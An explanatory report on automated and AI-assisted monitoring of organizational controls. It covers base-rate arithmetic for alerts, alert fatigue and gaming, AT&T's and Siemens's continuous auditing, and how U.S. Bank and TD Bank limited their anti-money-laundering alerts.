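# Using AI to Monitor an Organization's Own Safety Controls: Benefits and Risks

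## Safety controls, and what it means to check them automatically

A safety control is a procedure, check or barrier that an organization uses to prevent harm or catch it early. Examples include a pilot's test of the flaps before takeoff and a second signature on a large payment. Control monitoring means checking, on management's behalf, whether such controls are in place and whether people follow them. Supervisors and inspectors long did this by walking around, asking questions and reading samples of paperwork. Software has done part of the work since about 1990, when AT&T was among the first companies to try it. AI systems that read text are now taking on more of it.

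### From written rule to correction

One safety control is a two-person sign-off on risky software changes. An engineer who wants to change the code behind a shop's checkout page, for example, must first have someone else read and approve the change. Amazon reportedly tightened its version of the rule in March 2026, after outages in which its retail site lost millions of orders. It put about 335 critical systems under stricter review for three months, according to internal documents described in Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems* quotes a report that engineers had to have two people review their work before any coding change.

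AI's role in the outages is disputed. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times finding that an internal document first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Amazon responded that only one incident involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools.

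An automated monitor checks this rule using records. When a colleague approves a change, the deployment tool records the colleague's name, the time and the version of the code that the colleague read. The monitor looks for any change that went live without earlier approval from someone other than its author. When it finds one, it sends an alert that the change may have broken the rule. A person then decides whether the alert points to a violation, a permitted emergency or a mistake in the data. If it is a violation, somebody has to correct it, which may mean withdrawing the change, reviewing it late, or finding out why the engineer skipped the step. *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring*, a guide that the Institute of Internal Auditors issued in September 2025, recommends that every action plan name an owner and a completion date, and that later monitoring measure whether the plan worked.

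Each of these links can break. Knight Capital, an American brokerage, had problems at all of them on the morning of August 1, 2012, when its order router sent millions of unintended orders into the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission traced the loss to a software deployment in the preceding days (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, where old, defective code was still live.

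- **Rule.** Knight had no written procedure that required a second technician to review the deployment, although other groups at the firm had written procedures for theirs.
- **Record.** The unwanted positions piled up in an account that also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where they came from. The firm's main risk-monitoring tool lagged when volumes were high and gave inaccurate reports.
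- **Check.** No control compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to anything that would stop trading.
- **Alert.** From about 8:01 that morning an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified the error, well before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them.
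- **Decision.** Senior staff saw the positions growing at the open. The tool in front of them did not display the limits, so a viewer had to know them by heart to recognize a breach.
- **Correction.** Knight had no supervisory procedures for responding to an incident, and it stayed connected to the market while its technology staff looked for the cause.

The SEC was judging Knight's trading controls as a whole, so the six failures were not all in the monitoring of a single rule. Even so, it seems unlikely that fixing only one of them would have been enough. A properly labeled alert at 8:01 would have helped only if someone who knew how to respond had read it.

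Some violations of a control leave far less evidence. If an engineer deploys an urgent fix outside the deployment tool, the tool has no record for the check to examine. When a colleague approves 400 lines of code without reading them, the record looks the same as it would after a proper review.

### Control, monitoring and audit

The sign-off is a control. A nightly script that lists changes without a sign-off is monitoring. A deployment tool that blocks unapproved code is also a control, because it stops the change instead of reporting it. People easily confuse controls with monitoring because both may be part of the same software, but monitoring depends more on people reacting. Knight's risk tool was only monitoring, since it showed positions after the trades had happened and wasn't connected to the entry of new orders.

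Continuous monitoring also differs from continuous auditing in who does it. The IIA's *Continuous Auditing* (2015), the previous edition of the guide, defines continuous monitoring as a management process that continually checks whether internal controls are operating effectively. Continuous auditing uses much the same techniques (automated, frequent tests of controls or transactions), but the people who run it are independent auditors, who are not controlled or paid by those they check and do not share their interests. The IIA's current guide divides these roles into three lines. Operating managers own the risks and the controls, compliance and risk departments oversee them, and internal audit is separate and gives assurance about both.

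The practical question is who receives the alerts and who may change the settings. A manager under pressure to release software quickly has more reason than an independent auditor to loosen a threshold that keeps producing awkward alerts. The IIA therefore wants auditors to test management's monitoring as well as the controls beneath it, including who can alter the monitoring software and what managers did about the anomalies it found. Where managers monitor thoroughly, auditors can do less testing of their own. The guide also warns auditors who hand their techniques over to management not to become responsible for the resulting monitoring, since they would then be auditing their own work.

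For automation, the most important distinction is between checking that people followed a procedure and testing whether the procedure works. *AS 2201*, a financial auditing standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees company auditors in the United States, formally separates design effectiveness from operating effectiveness. A control is well designed if it would prevent or detect serious errors or fraud when competent people with the proper authority operate it as prescribed. It operates effectively if it is running as designed and the person performing it has that authority and competence. A control with some deviations can still count as effective.

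Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) makes a similar distinction for physical hazards. HSE (2006), its guidance for companies such as chemical producers, emphasizes checking whether risk controls "are effective and operating as intended". HSE's *Application of performance indicators in the explosives sectors* also favors monitoring both whether controls stay in use and how they affect safety.

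Most automated monitoring checks only whether a control was carried out, not whether it worked. A script can establish that all 5,000 changes last month carried a second approval, but not that the approvals caught any bad code. If reviewers spend ten seconds on each change, the company will have little protection even though every change was approved. The PCAOB ranks the kinds of evidence an auditor can gather, from weakest to strongest, as asking people, observing them, inspecting documents and performing the control again. Reading approval records counts as inspecting documents. Performing the control again would mean having a new reviewer go through the code to see what the first one missed.

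### Three kinds of monitor

The simplest monitor applies fixed rules. Someone writes down in advance the conditions that count as a violation, such as "approver and author are the same person". In computer security this is called signature detection, and *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the standard account of its merits. Signature detection finds known violations quickly and works well for anything a policy can state exactly. It has difficulty with violations nobody foresaw, and people must keep the list of conditions up to date.

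A statistical monitor learns what is normal and flags departures from it. For the sign-off, it might flag a reviewer whose approvals arrive within seconds, or a pair of engineers who approve only each other's work. It can catch abuses that no written condition covers. But unusual behavior isn't always wrong, and a reviewer may be fast because the changes are trivial. Axelsson also notes that an attacker can gradually train the system to accept illegitimate activity as ordinary. The same can happen without an attacker if everybody in a department skips the review, because the monitor then learns that skipping it is normal.

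Language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, can interpret the meaning of documents and logs. While a fixed rule can confirm that the box for "reason for emergency release" has been filled in, a language model can compare the reason with the incident log and flag that there was no emergency. It can detect that a change described as a spelling correction also alters how the site calculates prices, or that the reviewer's comments concern a different file. It can also compare a new policy with the old procedures and list where they conflict, a task that previously needed a person.

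The IIA discusses natural language processing, the broader family of techniques that includes these models. It lists emails, contracts, invoices and reports as suitable material, and suggests using the tools to find missing terms in policy documents or signs of collusion in staff messages. It gives no error rates for any of these uses.

A model that can read code can also repeat part of the review, which moves automated monitoring toward the strongest kind of evidence on the auditors' scale. But its alerts are harder to settle, because two competent engineers may disagree about whether a review was superficial, while anyone can look up whether an approval exists. The model also depends on the documents it reads. In the one outage where Amazon acknowledged a role for AI tools, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A monitor that relies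 on the same wiki for the rules could make the same error, and might well report the engineer as compliant.

### What organizations hope to gain

The usual argument for automation starts with coverage. Software can test everything, whereas auditors once tested a sample, and the difference is large when violations are rare. If one change in a thousand skipped its review, an auditor who checks 50 random changes has about a 5% chance of finding a violation.

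Automated checks can also run sooner and more often. The IIA describes traditional control testing as cyclical, perhaps months after the events, while an automated test for duplicate payments can run every day. More frequent testing is not always better, and the guide suggests testing purchase cards monthly to match the card companies' statements. Automated checks are also said to be more consistent. A fixed rule treats changes by senior and junior engineers the same way, and fatigue doesn't affect it. Language models are less consistent, because rewording the same facts can change their answer.

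Automated monitoring also leaves a lasting record of what the software tested, what it found and what people did next, so investigators can reconstruct who knew of a problem and when. The regulator used Knight's 97 emails in this way, although Knight had not acted on them when they were sent.

### The arithmetic of rare violations

When violations are rare, a monitor with full coverage can raise far more false alarms than true alerts. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 cases a month, of which 100 are real violations. It catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,900 cases. That produces 90 true alerts and 1,998 false alarms, which are alerts about cases that broke no rule. The monitor's precision, the share of its alerts that are real violations, is 90 out of 2,088, or about 4%. If each alert takes 20 minutes to review, the reviews take roughly 700 hours a month, which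 is more than four people's full-time work.

Now let the monitor wrongly flag 0.2% and leave the rest alone.

| Per month | 2% wrongly flagged | 0.2% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | 1,998 | about 200 |
| Precision | about 4% | about 31% |
| Review time | about 700 hours | about 97 hours |

In general, if *p* is the share of cases that are violations, *d* the share of violations that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of compliant cases that it wrongly flags, then

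precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, precision depends mostly on *f*. Raising detection from 90% to 100% in the first column would lift precision only from 4.3% to 4.8%. Axelsson worked through a harder case, a small computer network with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each of which touched ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion could flag no more than about one in 100,000 normal records if two-thirds of its alarms were to be real. Hearing "90% accurate" and forgetting how rare the target is is known as the base-rate fallacy.

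A monitor looks worse as a company's behavior improves, because a larger share of its alerts are false. The IIA acknowledges that a new system may flag many transactions, but expects the work of sorting through them to shrink as controls and analysis improve. Here, only better analysis would reduce that work much. If the company in the example cut its violations from 100 a month to 10, the monitor would still send about 2,000 alerts, and fewer than one in 200 would be real.

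The calculations so far assume that reviewers deal properly with every alert. If they act on only half of the true alerts, the company stops 45 of its 100 monthly violations, even though the monitor detects 90. The success rates of the steps multiply, so if a fifth of the corrections also don't last, the figure drops to 36. Raising detection from 90% to 95% adds five true alerts a month, far fewer than the 45 that reviewers fail to act on.

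### How people respond to being monitored, and to monitoring

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention that sets in when people receive too many alerts, or too many false or repeated ones. At 4% precision, a reviewer who closed every alert unread as a false alarm would be right about 96% of the time, so reviewers have some excuse for inattention. Axelsson thought that most operators would lose faith in a system well before half its alarms were false. He was extrapolating from studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, because nobody had yet run the experiment in computer security. Banks that screen transactions have since provided better measurements. Axelsson also repeated burglars' old advice to tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

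Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output, or the lack of it, instead of checking for oneself. Relying on the lack of output is more tempting. In the example, only 10 of the 97,912 cases the monitor leaves unflagged are violations, so 99.99% of unflagged cases are fine. This adds little reassurance, because 99.9% of all cases would be fine without a monitor. An engineer who stops reading changes closely because they assume the monitor would catch any problem will let all ten violations through.

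People also change their behavior when they are monitored. Gaming means changing what the monitor records without achieving the safety that the rule was meant to bring, as when two engineers agree to approve each other's changes unread. If a language model checks for thoughtful review comments, engineers may submit comments that only sound thoughtful, which another language model can write. Offense displacement occurs when the violations an organization monitors fall while others rise. If the sign-off covers code but not configuration files, engineers in a hurry may start making their risky changes in configuration files, and the monthly compliance figures will improve even though the risky changes continue.

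Skill erosion, the loss of an ability that people no longer practice because a machine does the work, happens more slowly. It can go unnoticed until the machine is gone, as one accounting firm found after automating part of its bookkeeping. Engineers who do the sign-off could lose the ability to read unfamiliar code and see what is wrong with it. They need that ability both to review a change and to judge whether the monitor's alert about it is true.

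## Continuous auditing at AT&T and Siemens

One of the first systems for continuous auditing checked telephone bills at AT&T. The company ran its billing on very large mainframes, often with copies in several data centers, which left auditors little paper to inspect. An internal audit survey had identified such systems as a potentially very large risk. In response, Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, built the Continuous Process Auditing System (CPAS) and described it in *Continuous Process Audit System* (1989). Later writers usually date the field from Vasarhelyi and Halper (1991, reprinted 2018), whose article *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* contrasted the new method with traditional audits.

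### What the AT&T system compared

CPAS stayed outside the billing system. As Vasarhelyi (1996) explained in *The CPAS / CCM experiences*, it copied reports that the billing system already produced for managers and sent them over a data network to an independent audit workstation, where software extracted the figures and stored them in a database. An auditor who logged in saw the billing system as a flowchart and could open any part for more detail or look up a copy of the report behind the figures.

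Vasarhelyi uses the term "metric" for a figure taken directly from a report. For billing, the metrics included the number of bills due to go out, the number held back because of serious errors in the data, and the total amount billed. CPAS compared each metric with a standard and displayed an alarm when the metric exceeded it. It also checked whether the metrics were consistent with each other. For instance, the dollars billed should equal the value of the invoices received, minus those that failed the system's checks, plus or minus any change in the amount held back. The expected figures had to allow for the day or week and the season.

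Vasarhelyi extended this idea to a whole process, using a hypothetical system for billing long-distance calls. Independent telephone companies send in their call records on magnetic tape, and seven steps later the customer gets a bill. The units an auditor can count change along the way, from tapes to datasets, then to messages and call-minutes, then to accounts and dollars, and finally to printed bills. The auditor therefore needs to know the usual conversion rate between each step and the next, and how much it normally varies. If a million call-minutes usually produce about $150,000 in charges but produce only $120,000 one night, either customers made unusually cheap calls or the system lost or mispriced some of them, and the auditor knows which step to check.

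Tests like these are good at finding losses and processing errors but much weaker against someone who keeps the totals right. For example, if a clerk moves charges from a friend's account to a stranger's, every equation still balances.

Based on experience with the system, Vasarhelyi recommended four levels of alarm. Minor alarms concern faults in the auditing system itself. Low-level operational alarms go to the managers who run the billing system. More serious alarms go to the auditor and trigger an audit of the specific exception, and the highest level warns the auditors and top management of a crisis. Sending operational alarms to managers was practical because they could fix a failed billing run the same day. It also meant that a system built for independent auditors was doing some of management's own monitoring.

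Vasarhelyi thought that most organizations probably lacked the data and experience to set thresholds for the alarms, and he expected them to learn by running a system like CPAS. The developers tested their prototype on two very large financial systems. The first was changing rapidly, so they installed some basic tests and added more as they worked with the auditors. They interviewed auditors, read old working papers and tried to draw out unwritten rules of thumb. The knowledge they needed was spread among many more people than they had expected, and the cost of describing the audited system and keeping the description up to date became a serious issue. But tests that auditors would normally do once a year could run every day, and auditors could concentrate on the exceptions.

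### Converting the audit program at Siemens

Siemens, the German engineering group, took up continuous auditing under pressure from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires public companies to document and test their financial controls every year. Siemens ran much of its business on software from SAP, which handles purchasing, payments and accounts. An audit of one site's SAP system took almost 70 person-days, plus travel, and the auditors could audit each site only about once every two years. Siemens wanted its existing internal IT auditors to meet the new requirements.

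*Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (Alles, Brennan, Vasarhelyi and colleagues, 2006, reprinted 2018) describes the pilot that followed in Siemens's US internal IT audit department. The team worked from the existing audit program because the company had already approved it and starting again would have cost more. The program consisted of written instructions for human auditors, so someone had to go through it and identify which parts software could test.

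Some audit instructions convert into software checks almost word for word. To check that passwords must have at least eight characters, the software reads one setting and compares it with eight. An instruction to check that access to the payment functions is "appropriate" is harder to convert, because a person has to decide what that means for a given site. The team could sometimes substitute a more specific test, such as whether any user has permission both to create a supplier and to pay it. This test is clearer but narrower, because it would miss a user who has only one of the two permissions but no business reason for it.

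At first, the auditors thought they could automate about 25% of the work. In the pilot, about half of the controls needed little or no change, and another quarter looked feasible to automate after some redesign. Siemens eventually found that it could automate 68% of the audit steps. Alles and colleagues concluded that people grossly underestimate how far audit procedures and audit judgment can be formalized, but they also found that some redesign of the audit was unavoidable.

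That conclusion seems fair, but 68% of the steps may not provide 68% of the protection. Steps with a definite right answer, like the password rule, tend to be easier to convert, so the remaining third contains more of the questions that need judgment. Siemens expected to drop some of those steps altogether, reasoning that the automated tests gave more frequent and more consistent evidence. Dropping a manual step is reasonable if the automated test covers the same risk, but not if that step was the only one in which somebody asked a manager to explain what they had approved.

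The gain in speed is easier to defend. If someone changed a setting the day after an audit, it could stay wrong for two years, whereas a daily test would find it by the next day. But a daily test checks the setting only at the moment it runs. An administrator who turns off a payment check at noon and restores it before the next test will go undetected unless the monitor also reads the record of changes.

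### Alarm floods, ranking and routing

A monitor that checks settings can send more alarms than staff can handle at once, even if every alarm is correct. Suppose a company runs 100 tests on each of 40 sites, and 5% of the settings differ from the standard. The monitor sends 200 alarms on the first morning. A wrong setting stays wrong until somebody changes it, so unless the software suppresses repeats, the monitor sends the same 200 the next morning. This problem is different from the false alarms that overwhelm reviewers when violations are rare.

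The Siemens auditors worried that their colleagues would ignore the alarms or switch them off, especially in the early stages, according to *Reducing Barriers to Adoption of CCM Through Alarm Management* (Best, Singh and Halliday, 2023). Alles and colleagues treated preventing alarm floods as one of the project's critical tasks. Their remedy was to arrange the alarms in a hierarchy and send each one to people according to their role. For example, an alarm about a minimum password length set one character too short might go to the site's SAP administrator, while one about a setting that lets the same person create a supplier and pay it would go straight to the auditors.

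Ranking and routing alarms reduces the number of messages each person gets, but not the number of settings somebody has to fix. It also depends on the ranking being correct. If the designers wrongly class an alarm as minor, it will go to a junior administrator, and the auditors may never hear of it. Sending alarms to the people who know the system best also carries some risk, since they often chose the settings.

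Best and colleagues interviewed six assurance professionals in Australia in 2021. One said that when disregard of the rules is widespread, it sets off so many alarms that people switch them off. The alarms people switch off in that case are accurate ones. Another interviewee preferred to wait for a trend, so a single exception would raise no alarm, but more than three months of exceptions might. That could suit a company tracking how many employees have finished their security training, but it would be a bad rule for a pilot's test of the flaps, where one omission can cause a crash.

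The interviews also show that alarm thresholds can be awkward to set. Best and colleagues ask, but don't settle, whether a company that aims for 95% compliance and achieves 94% month after month should get an alarm every month. They suggest giving different people different thresholds. In their example, a board hears about security training only when more than 5% of employees have failed both the training and their last five phishing tests, in which the company sends staff fake scam emails. The heads of IT and human resources see every missed session. One interviewee also favored turning alarms into service desk tickets, so that somebody is accountable for acting on the exception. The study consisted of six interviews and took no measurements, so these ideas from experienced people are untested.

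### Who may alter the monitor

Anyone who can switch off an alarm can defeat the monitor, so the Siemens team had to consider where to put the monitor. At AT&T, Vasarhelyi had regarded the use of copied reports as a first stage. In the second stage, auditors would place software probes inside the audited system to follow individual transactions. He warned that the probes might slow the system down, and advised installing them when the company was replacing or overhauling it anyway.

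Another weakness of probes, more important for independence, is that the administrators of the audited system can usually change anything inside it, including a probe. Administrators whose own work is being audited could turn the probe off or alter what it reports. The Siemens pilot therefore ran as a completely separate system, which could read from the SAP software but not write to it. An SAP administrator could not change the tests, and a fault in the tests could not damage the company's accounts.

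A separate monitor that can only read data cannot stop a bad payment, and it still relies on the audited system to supply accurate data. Somebody also has to run the monitor, and an auditor under pressure from management might raise a threshold, delete a test or close an alarm without investigating it.

The usual answer is to log the monitoring itself, and Alles and colleagues discuss what the log should contain. Two years earlier, three of them, Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi, had made a stronger proposal in *Restoring Auditor Credibility* (2004). They wanted a "black box" log, like an aircraft's flight recorder, that would record what the auditors did, including their dealings with management and their choice of tests. A third party would control the log, and nobody could edit it. If the company discovered a fraud after an auditor had turned off a test, investigators could see who had made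 the change and when.

A log like this deters tampering only if people expect someone to read it. It also needs to record more for a language model than for a fixed rule. The Siemens tests changed when a person changed them, but a language model's verdicts can shift when the supplier releases a new version or someone rewords the instructions, even if every threshold stays the same. To reconstruct a decision, investigators would need the model version, the instructions and the documents the model read.

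The bribery scandal at Siemens gave a reason to care about pressure from above. In July 2008, after the scandal, the company announced that it would monitor purchases and payments across the group, using data from 800 SAP installations and 500 other business systems in 1,300 business units and 190 countries. Treasury & Risk's *Raising Red Flags* (2008) quotes John Verver, a vice president at the software company ACL, who called it the largest project of its kind and suggested that such technology might have spared Siemens the scandal.

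Verver was selling the technology, and the claim is hard to judge. Software that checks payments can flag a supplier without a proper address, or a consultant whose fees have no matching contract. It would be less likely to catch a bribe that a senior manager had approved and supported with a plausible invoice. Even if it did flag such a payment, the alert would need to reach someone independent enough to pursue it.

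### Did monitoring improve controls?

The designers at AT&T and Siemens explain how to build a monitor, while *Examining the Potential Benefits of Internal Control Monitoring Technology* (Masli, Peters and colleagues, 2010) compares companies that adopted monitoring technology with companies that did not, in the years after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The adopters were less likely to have a material weakness, which is a flaw in financial controls serious enough that a major error could get through. Under the PCAOB's standard, even one such weakness means a company's financial controls are not effective. The adopters' audit fees and the time their audits took also rose less.

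These results are encouraging, but the companies chose whether to adopt monitoring software. A company with competent finance staff and a comfortable budget is more likely to buy it, and would probably have had fewer weaknesses anyway. Other companies may have bought the software after a particularly bad year and then improved partly because such years tend not to repeat. Researchers can adjust for measurable differences such as size, but the competence of a finance department is much harder to measure.

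A fall in reported weaknesses is also hard to interpret. A good monitor should find more problems, at least at first, so the fall could mean either that companies fixed their problems before the end of the year or that they failed to notice them. The first explanation is more likely for companies that had just invested in looking for problems, but the comparison can't establish it. Audit fees also don't include what the companies spent on the software and on the staff who dealt with its alerts.

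An experiment avoids the problem of selection because the researchers decide who gets monitored. In *Potential Functional and Dysfunctional Effects of Continuous Monitoring*, Hunton, Mauldin and Wheeler (2008) reported randomly assigning 72 experienced corporate managers to periodic or continuous monitoring, and to short-term or long-term incentives, and finding both good and bad effects on the managers' decisions. *The Accounting Review* retracted the article in 2015. Its findings are therefore not evidence for or against continuous monitoring, even where older literature cites them.

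In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, researchers hired students to identify euro coins. The researchers monitored the quality of the work and penalized mistakes, but did not monitor whether the students came on time or stole coins. Monitoring improved quality only when the penalties were harsh, but it substantially reduced punctuality either way. It had no effect on theft, and about 10% of the students stole.

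The loss of punctuality is a mild form of offense displacement. With mild penalties the employer did even worse, because punctuality fell and quality didn't improve. However, students in a temporary job differ from managers with careers to protect, and lateness differs from a safety violation. The experiment shows that monitoring one part of a job can harm another, but not how large that harm would be among a company's own staff or whether it would last once people got used to being monitored.

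### Language models and Sarbanes-Oxley testing

Much of the evidence for financial controls lies outside the settings that Siemens's software read. For example, a rule may require a finance manager to review the bank reconciliation within ten days of month-end. A tester has to find the reconciliation, look for the manager's approval, compare the dates, check that someone explained any unusual items, and write up the result. The documents may be PDFs, emails or screenshots. A language model can read all of these, so it can attempt some of the steps that Siemens could not automate.

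The average company's Sarbanes-Oxley program takes about 20,000 hours, roughly a year's work for ten people, according to a May 2026 Deloitte survey cited in *Startup Petual raises $25 million for its AI tools* (Grigera Naón, 2026). Half of the companies said their costs had risen, and 56% felt pressure to cut them. Petual, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, sells AI software that does the routine testing. Its chief executive, Snir Kodesh, told Grigera Naón that internal auditors spend 80% of their time on these tests and would like to spend 20%. Petual says more than 50 public companies use its software.

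Only 4% of the companies in Deloitte's survey said they used AI to test controls, while 58% said they planned to. Such plans deserve some caution. *Putting Continuous Auditing Theory into Practice* (Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi, 2008, reprinted 2018) cites a 2006 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey in which half of the responding companies already used some sort of continuous auditing and most of the rest planned to do so soon. Years later, fully implemented systems were still the exception. Adoption could well be faster this time, because a language model can work from a company's existing documents and needs less of the laborious rule-writing that slowed CPAS.

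Neither Petual's customer numbers nor Deloitte's survey measures how often these tools are right. Grigera Naón reports no error rates, either from Petual or from an independent source. Investors have put $45 million into the company, which shows that they expect demand, but demand could be strong even for a mediocre tool if it saves enough hours.

A buyer could test the tool without relying on the seller by giving it and some experienced auditors the same documents, with known control failures planted among records of sound controls. Someone with no stake in the result would count the mistakes. Because most controls pass, a single accuracy figure would mean little, so the buyer should look hardest at the planted failures that the tool marked as sound.

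## Alert overload in bank transaction monitoring

The auditors at Siemens worried that too many alarms would lead their colleagues to ignore them. Large banks deal with large numbers of alarms every day, because the law requires them to check billions of payments for signs of money laundering. Their software monitors customers rather than employees, so it is itself a safety control. Banks must also check that the software works, and two criminal cases against American banks revealed how managers responded when those checks found problems.

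### From payment to report

An American bank must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, generally within 30 days of detecting them. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* on TD Bank, which the bank accepted as accurate when it pleaded guilty in 2024, describes the usual steps. Software first checks transactions against rules that banks call scenarios and generates an alert when there is a match. A scenario might cover repeated cash deposits just under $10,000, since banks must file a separate report on any cash transaction above that amount. An analyst reviews the alert and either closes it or escalates it to a case, a fuller investigation of the customer. An investigator may ask the customer's branch to explain the payments before deciding whether to file a suspicious activity report.

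In 2017, the 19 large American banks surveyed in the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed just over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, which suggests that about 4% of alerts end in a report. Redhead (2021), in *The Future of Transaction Monitoring*, puts that share at 2% to 10% and estimates that roughly 70% to 95% of alerts are false alarms.

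Both sources have reason to portray the existing system as wasteful. The Bank Policy Institute lobbies for large banks, which want lighter reporting rules. Redhead used to work at HSBC and advises companies that sell compliance technology. The SWIFT Institute, which belongs to the banks' payment-messaging network, funded the study. The two sources' figures are still the best available, and they roughly agree.

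The 4% is also only a rough guide to precision. One report can cover several alerts, some reports start with a tip from a branch employee, and a report records only a suspicion of crime. Banks that kept track told the Institute that law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of their reports. This may be partly because banks file when in doubt. In *Testimony of John Court*, Court (2026) told a congressional subcommittee on the Institute's behalf that penalties for accidental omissions encourage banks to report too much.

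### How U.S. Bank fitted its alerts to its staff

In February 2018 U.S. Bank's parent company agreed to forfeit $528 million over failures in its monitoring, and two regulators announced penalties of $75 million and $185 million against the bank, according to the Federal Reserve (2018). The company also accepted the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which describes how the bank had limited its alerts since 2004.

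The bank used commercial software called SearchSpace, which had two kinds of monitor. The "Security Blanket" was a statistical monitor that scored every transaction each month by how unusual it was for that customer. The "Queries" were 22 fixed rules. On the vendor's advice, the bank set the Security Blanket to produce a fixed number of alerts a month, instead of an alert for every score above a chosen level of risk. The bank cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank itself had grown.

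Under a quota like this, whether a payment gets reviewed depends on what other customers did that month. A transfer that ranks 480th in a quiet month gets a review, but the same transfer could rank 700th in a busy month and get none. The bank also capped the six Queries that produced the most alerts. In June 2013, its report on wire transfers listed more than 57,000 customers with alerts, some possibly duplicates, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

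The bank based its alert limits on how many investigators it had, which for much of the period was 25 to 30. As early as 2005, someone at the bank noted internally that the limits were "increasingly based on staffing levels" and described this as a risk. In December 2009, the bank's anti-money-laundering officer wrote a memo asking to discuss more staff, but received no reply. After a second memo, the bank hired two more investigators.

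The bank knew what it was missing because it ran tests below the threshold. Employees sampled transactions that had fallen just short of triggering an alert, and investigators reviewed them as if they had triggered one. The threshold is probably low enough if few of these transactions deserve a report, but the bank should lower it if many do.

By October 2009 the bank had tested 47 such items, and 17 had led to a report. The December memo gave the rate as 26%, but 17 of 47 is 36%. Two years later, the employee who ran the tests put the rate at 30% to 80% for the four Queries tested, and FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) gives an average of 50%. So the transactions just below the bank's thresholds were roughly ten times as likely to justify a report as a typical alert at a large bank.

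These samples were small and came from near the threshold, where the rate should be highest, so they can't show how much the bank missed overall. A later review, ordered by the bank's regulator, gives a better estimate. The bank reanalyzed six months of transactions without the old limits, which produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 late reports, on transactions worth $719 million. About 9% of the alerts led to a report, far below the rates in the samples but about double the industry's 4%. Some of the reports concerned money transfers by non-customers, which the bank had not monitored. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the 2,121 reports, covering $318 million, to the suppression of alerts.

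Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank didn't have enough investigators to handle the extra alerts. In April 2012 it stopped the tests instead. The reason given in the minutes was that a majority of those customers would eventually cross the threshold anyway, but this claim was based on a small sample in which fewer than half had done so. The bank's parent later admitted that the bank stopped the tests mainly because they kept finding reportable activity that it lacked the resources to address.

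A new anti-money-laundering officer soon ordered an end to the Security Blanket's quota. In February 2013 the bank replaced it with a score threshold, but chose a score that would produce about 500 alerts a month. An outsider who looked only at the settings would have thought the limit was based on risk.

An independent check might have caught this. The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had recommended one since 2008. As late as 2013, the employee who managed SearchSpace was writing the validation himself. He asked a colleague to confirm having read it, and assured the colleague that this did not count as validation. He estimated that outside auditors would cost at least "tens of thousands" of dollars. From 2015 the bank spent more than $200 million on improvements, and by 2018 it had 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts.

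### TD Bank's flat budget

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, limited its monitoring mainly by excluding transactions from it. The bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay more than $1.8 billion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). After about 2011, its software did not screen domestic automated clearinghouse payments, the electronic transfers that carry most wages and bill payments. It also did not screen most checks or any transfers between accounts at the bank.

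Official summaries, including the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*, report that 92% of transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored. The 92% is a share of the number of transactions; by value, 74% went unmonitored. The figures below for monitored transactions are calculated from these percentages.

| January 2018 to April 2024 | Not monitored | Monitored |
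|---|---|---|
| Number of transactions | 14.6 billion (92%) | about 1.3 billion (8%) |
| Value | $18.3 trillion (74%) | about $6.4 trillion (26%) |
| Average size | about $1,250 | about $5,000 |

The monitored transactions were about four times as large on average as the excluded ones, so the exclusions were not as indiscriminate as the 92% figure makes them seem. A bank can reasonably spend less effort monitoring wage payments than large wire transfers. But TD Bank never systematically reviewed the exclusions it had begun making in 2008. In a 2012 risk assessment, the bank raised its rating for clearinghouse payments to medium, largely because nobody was monitoring them. Staff proposed new monitoring scenarios, but an executive rejected them.

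The U.S. Department of Justice found that from at least 2014 to late 2022 the bank added no scenarios and made no substantive changes to the ones it ran, though it removed at least nine. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) reports that the bank added a dozen scenarios between 2013 and 2015, so it may have stopped adding them slightly later than prosecutors say. Around 2011 the bank switched off several scenarios for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to recalibrate them. They stayed off until late 2022, and two money-laundering networks moved hundreds of millions of dollars in the meantime.

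Even when TD Bank extended its monitoring, the added coverage could be ineffective. In 2020 it added Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, to two scenarios designed for wire transfers. The scenarios flagged personal customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But the bank limited personal Zelle activity to $10,000 in any 30 days, so almost no customer could trigger an alert through Zelle alone. The bank then told its regulator that it was using scenarios to monitor Zelle, which was literally true but misleading.

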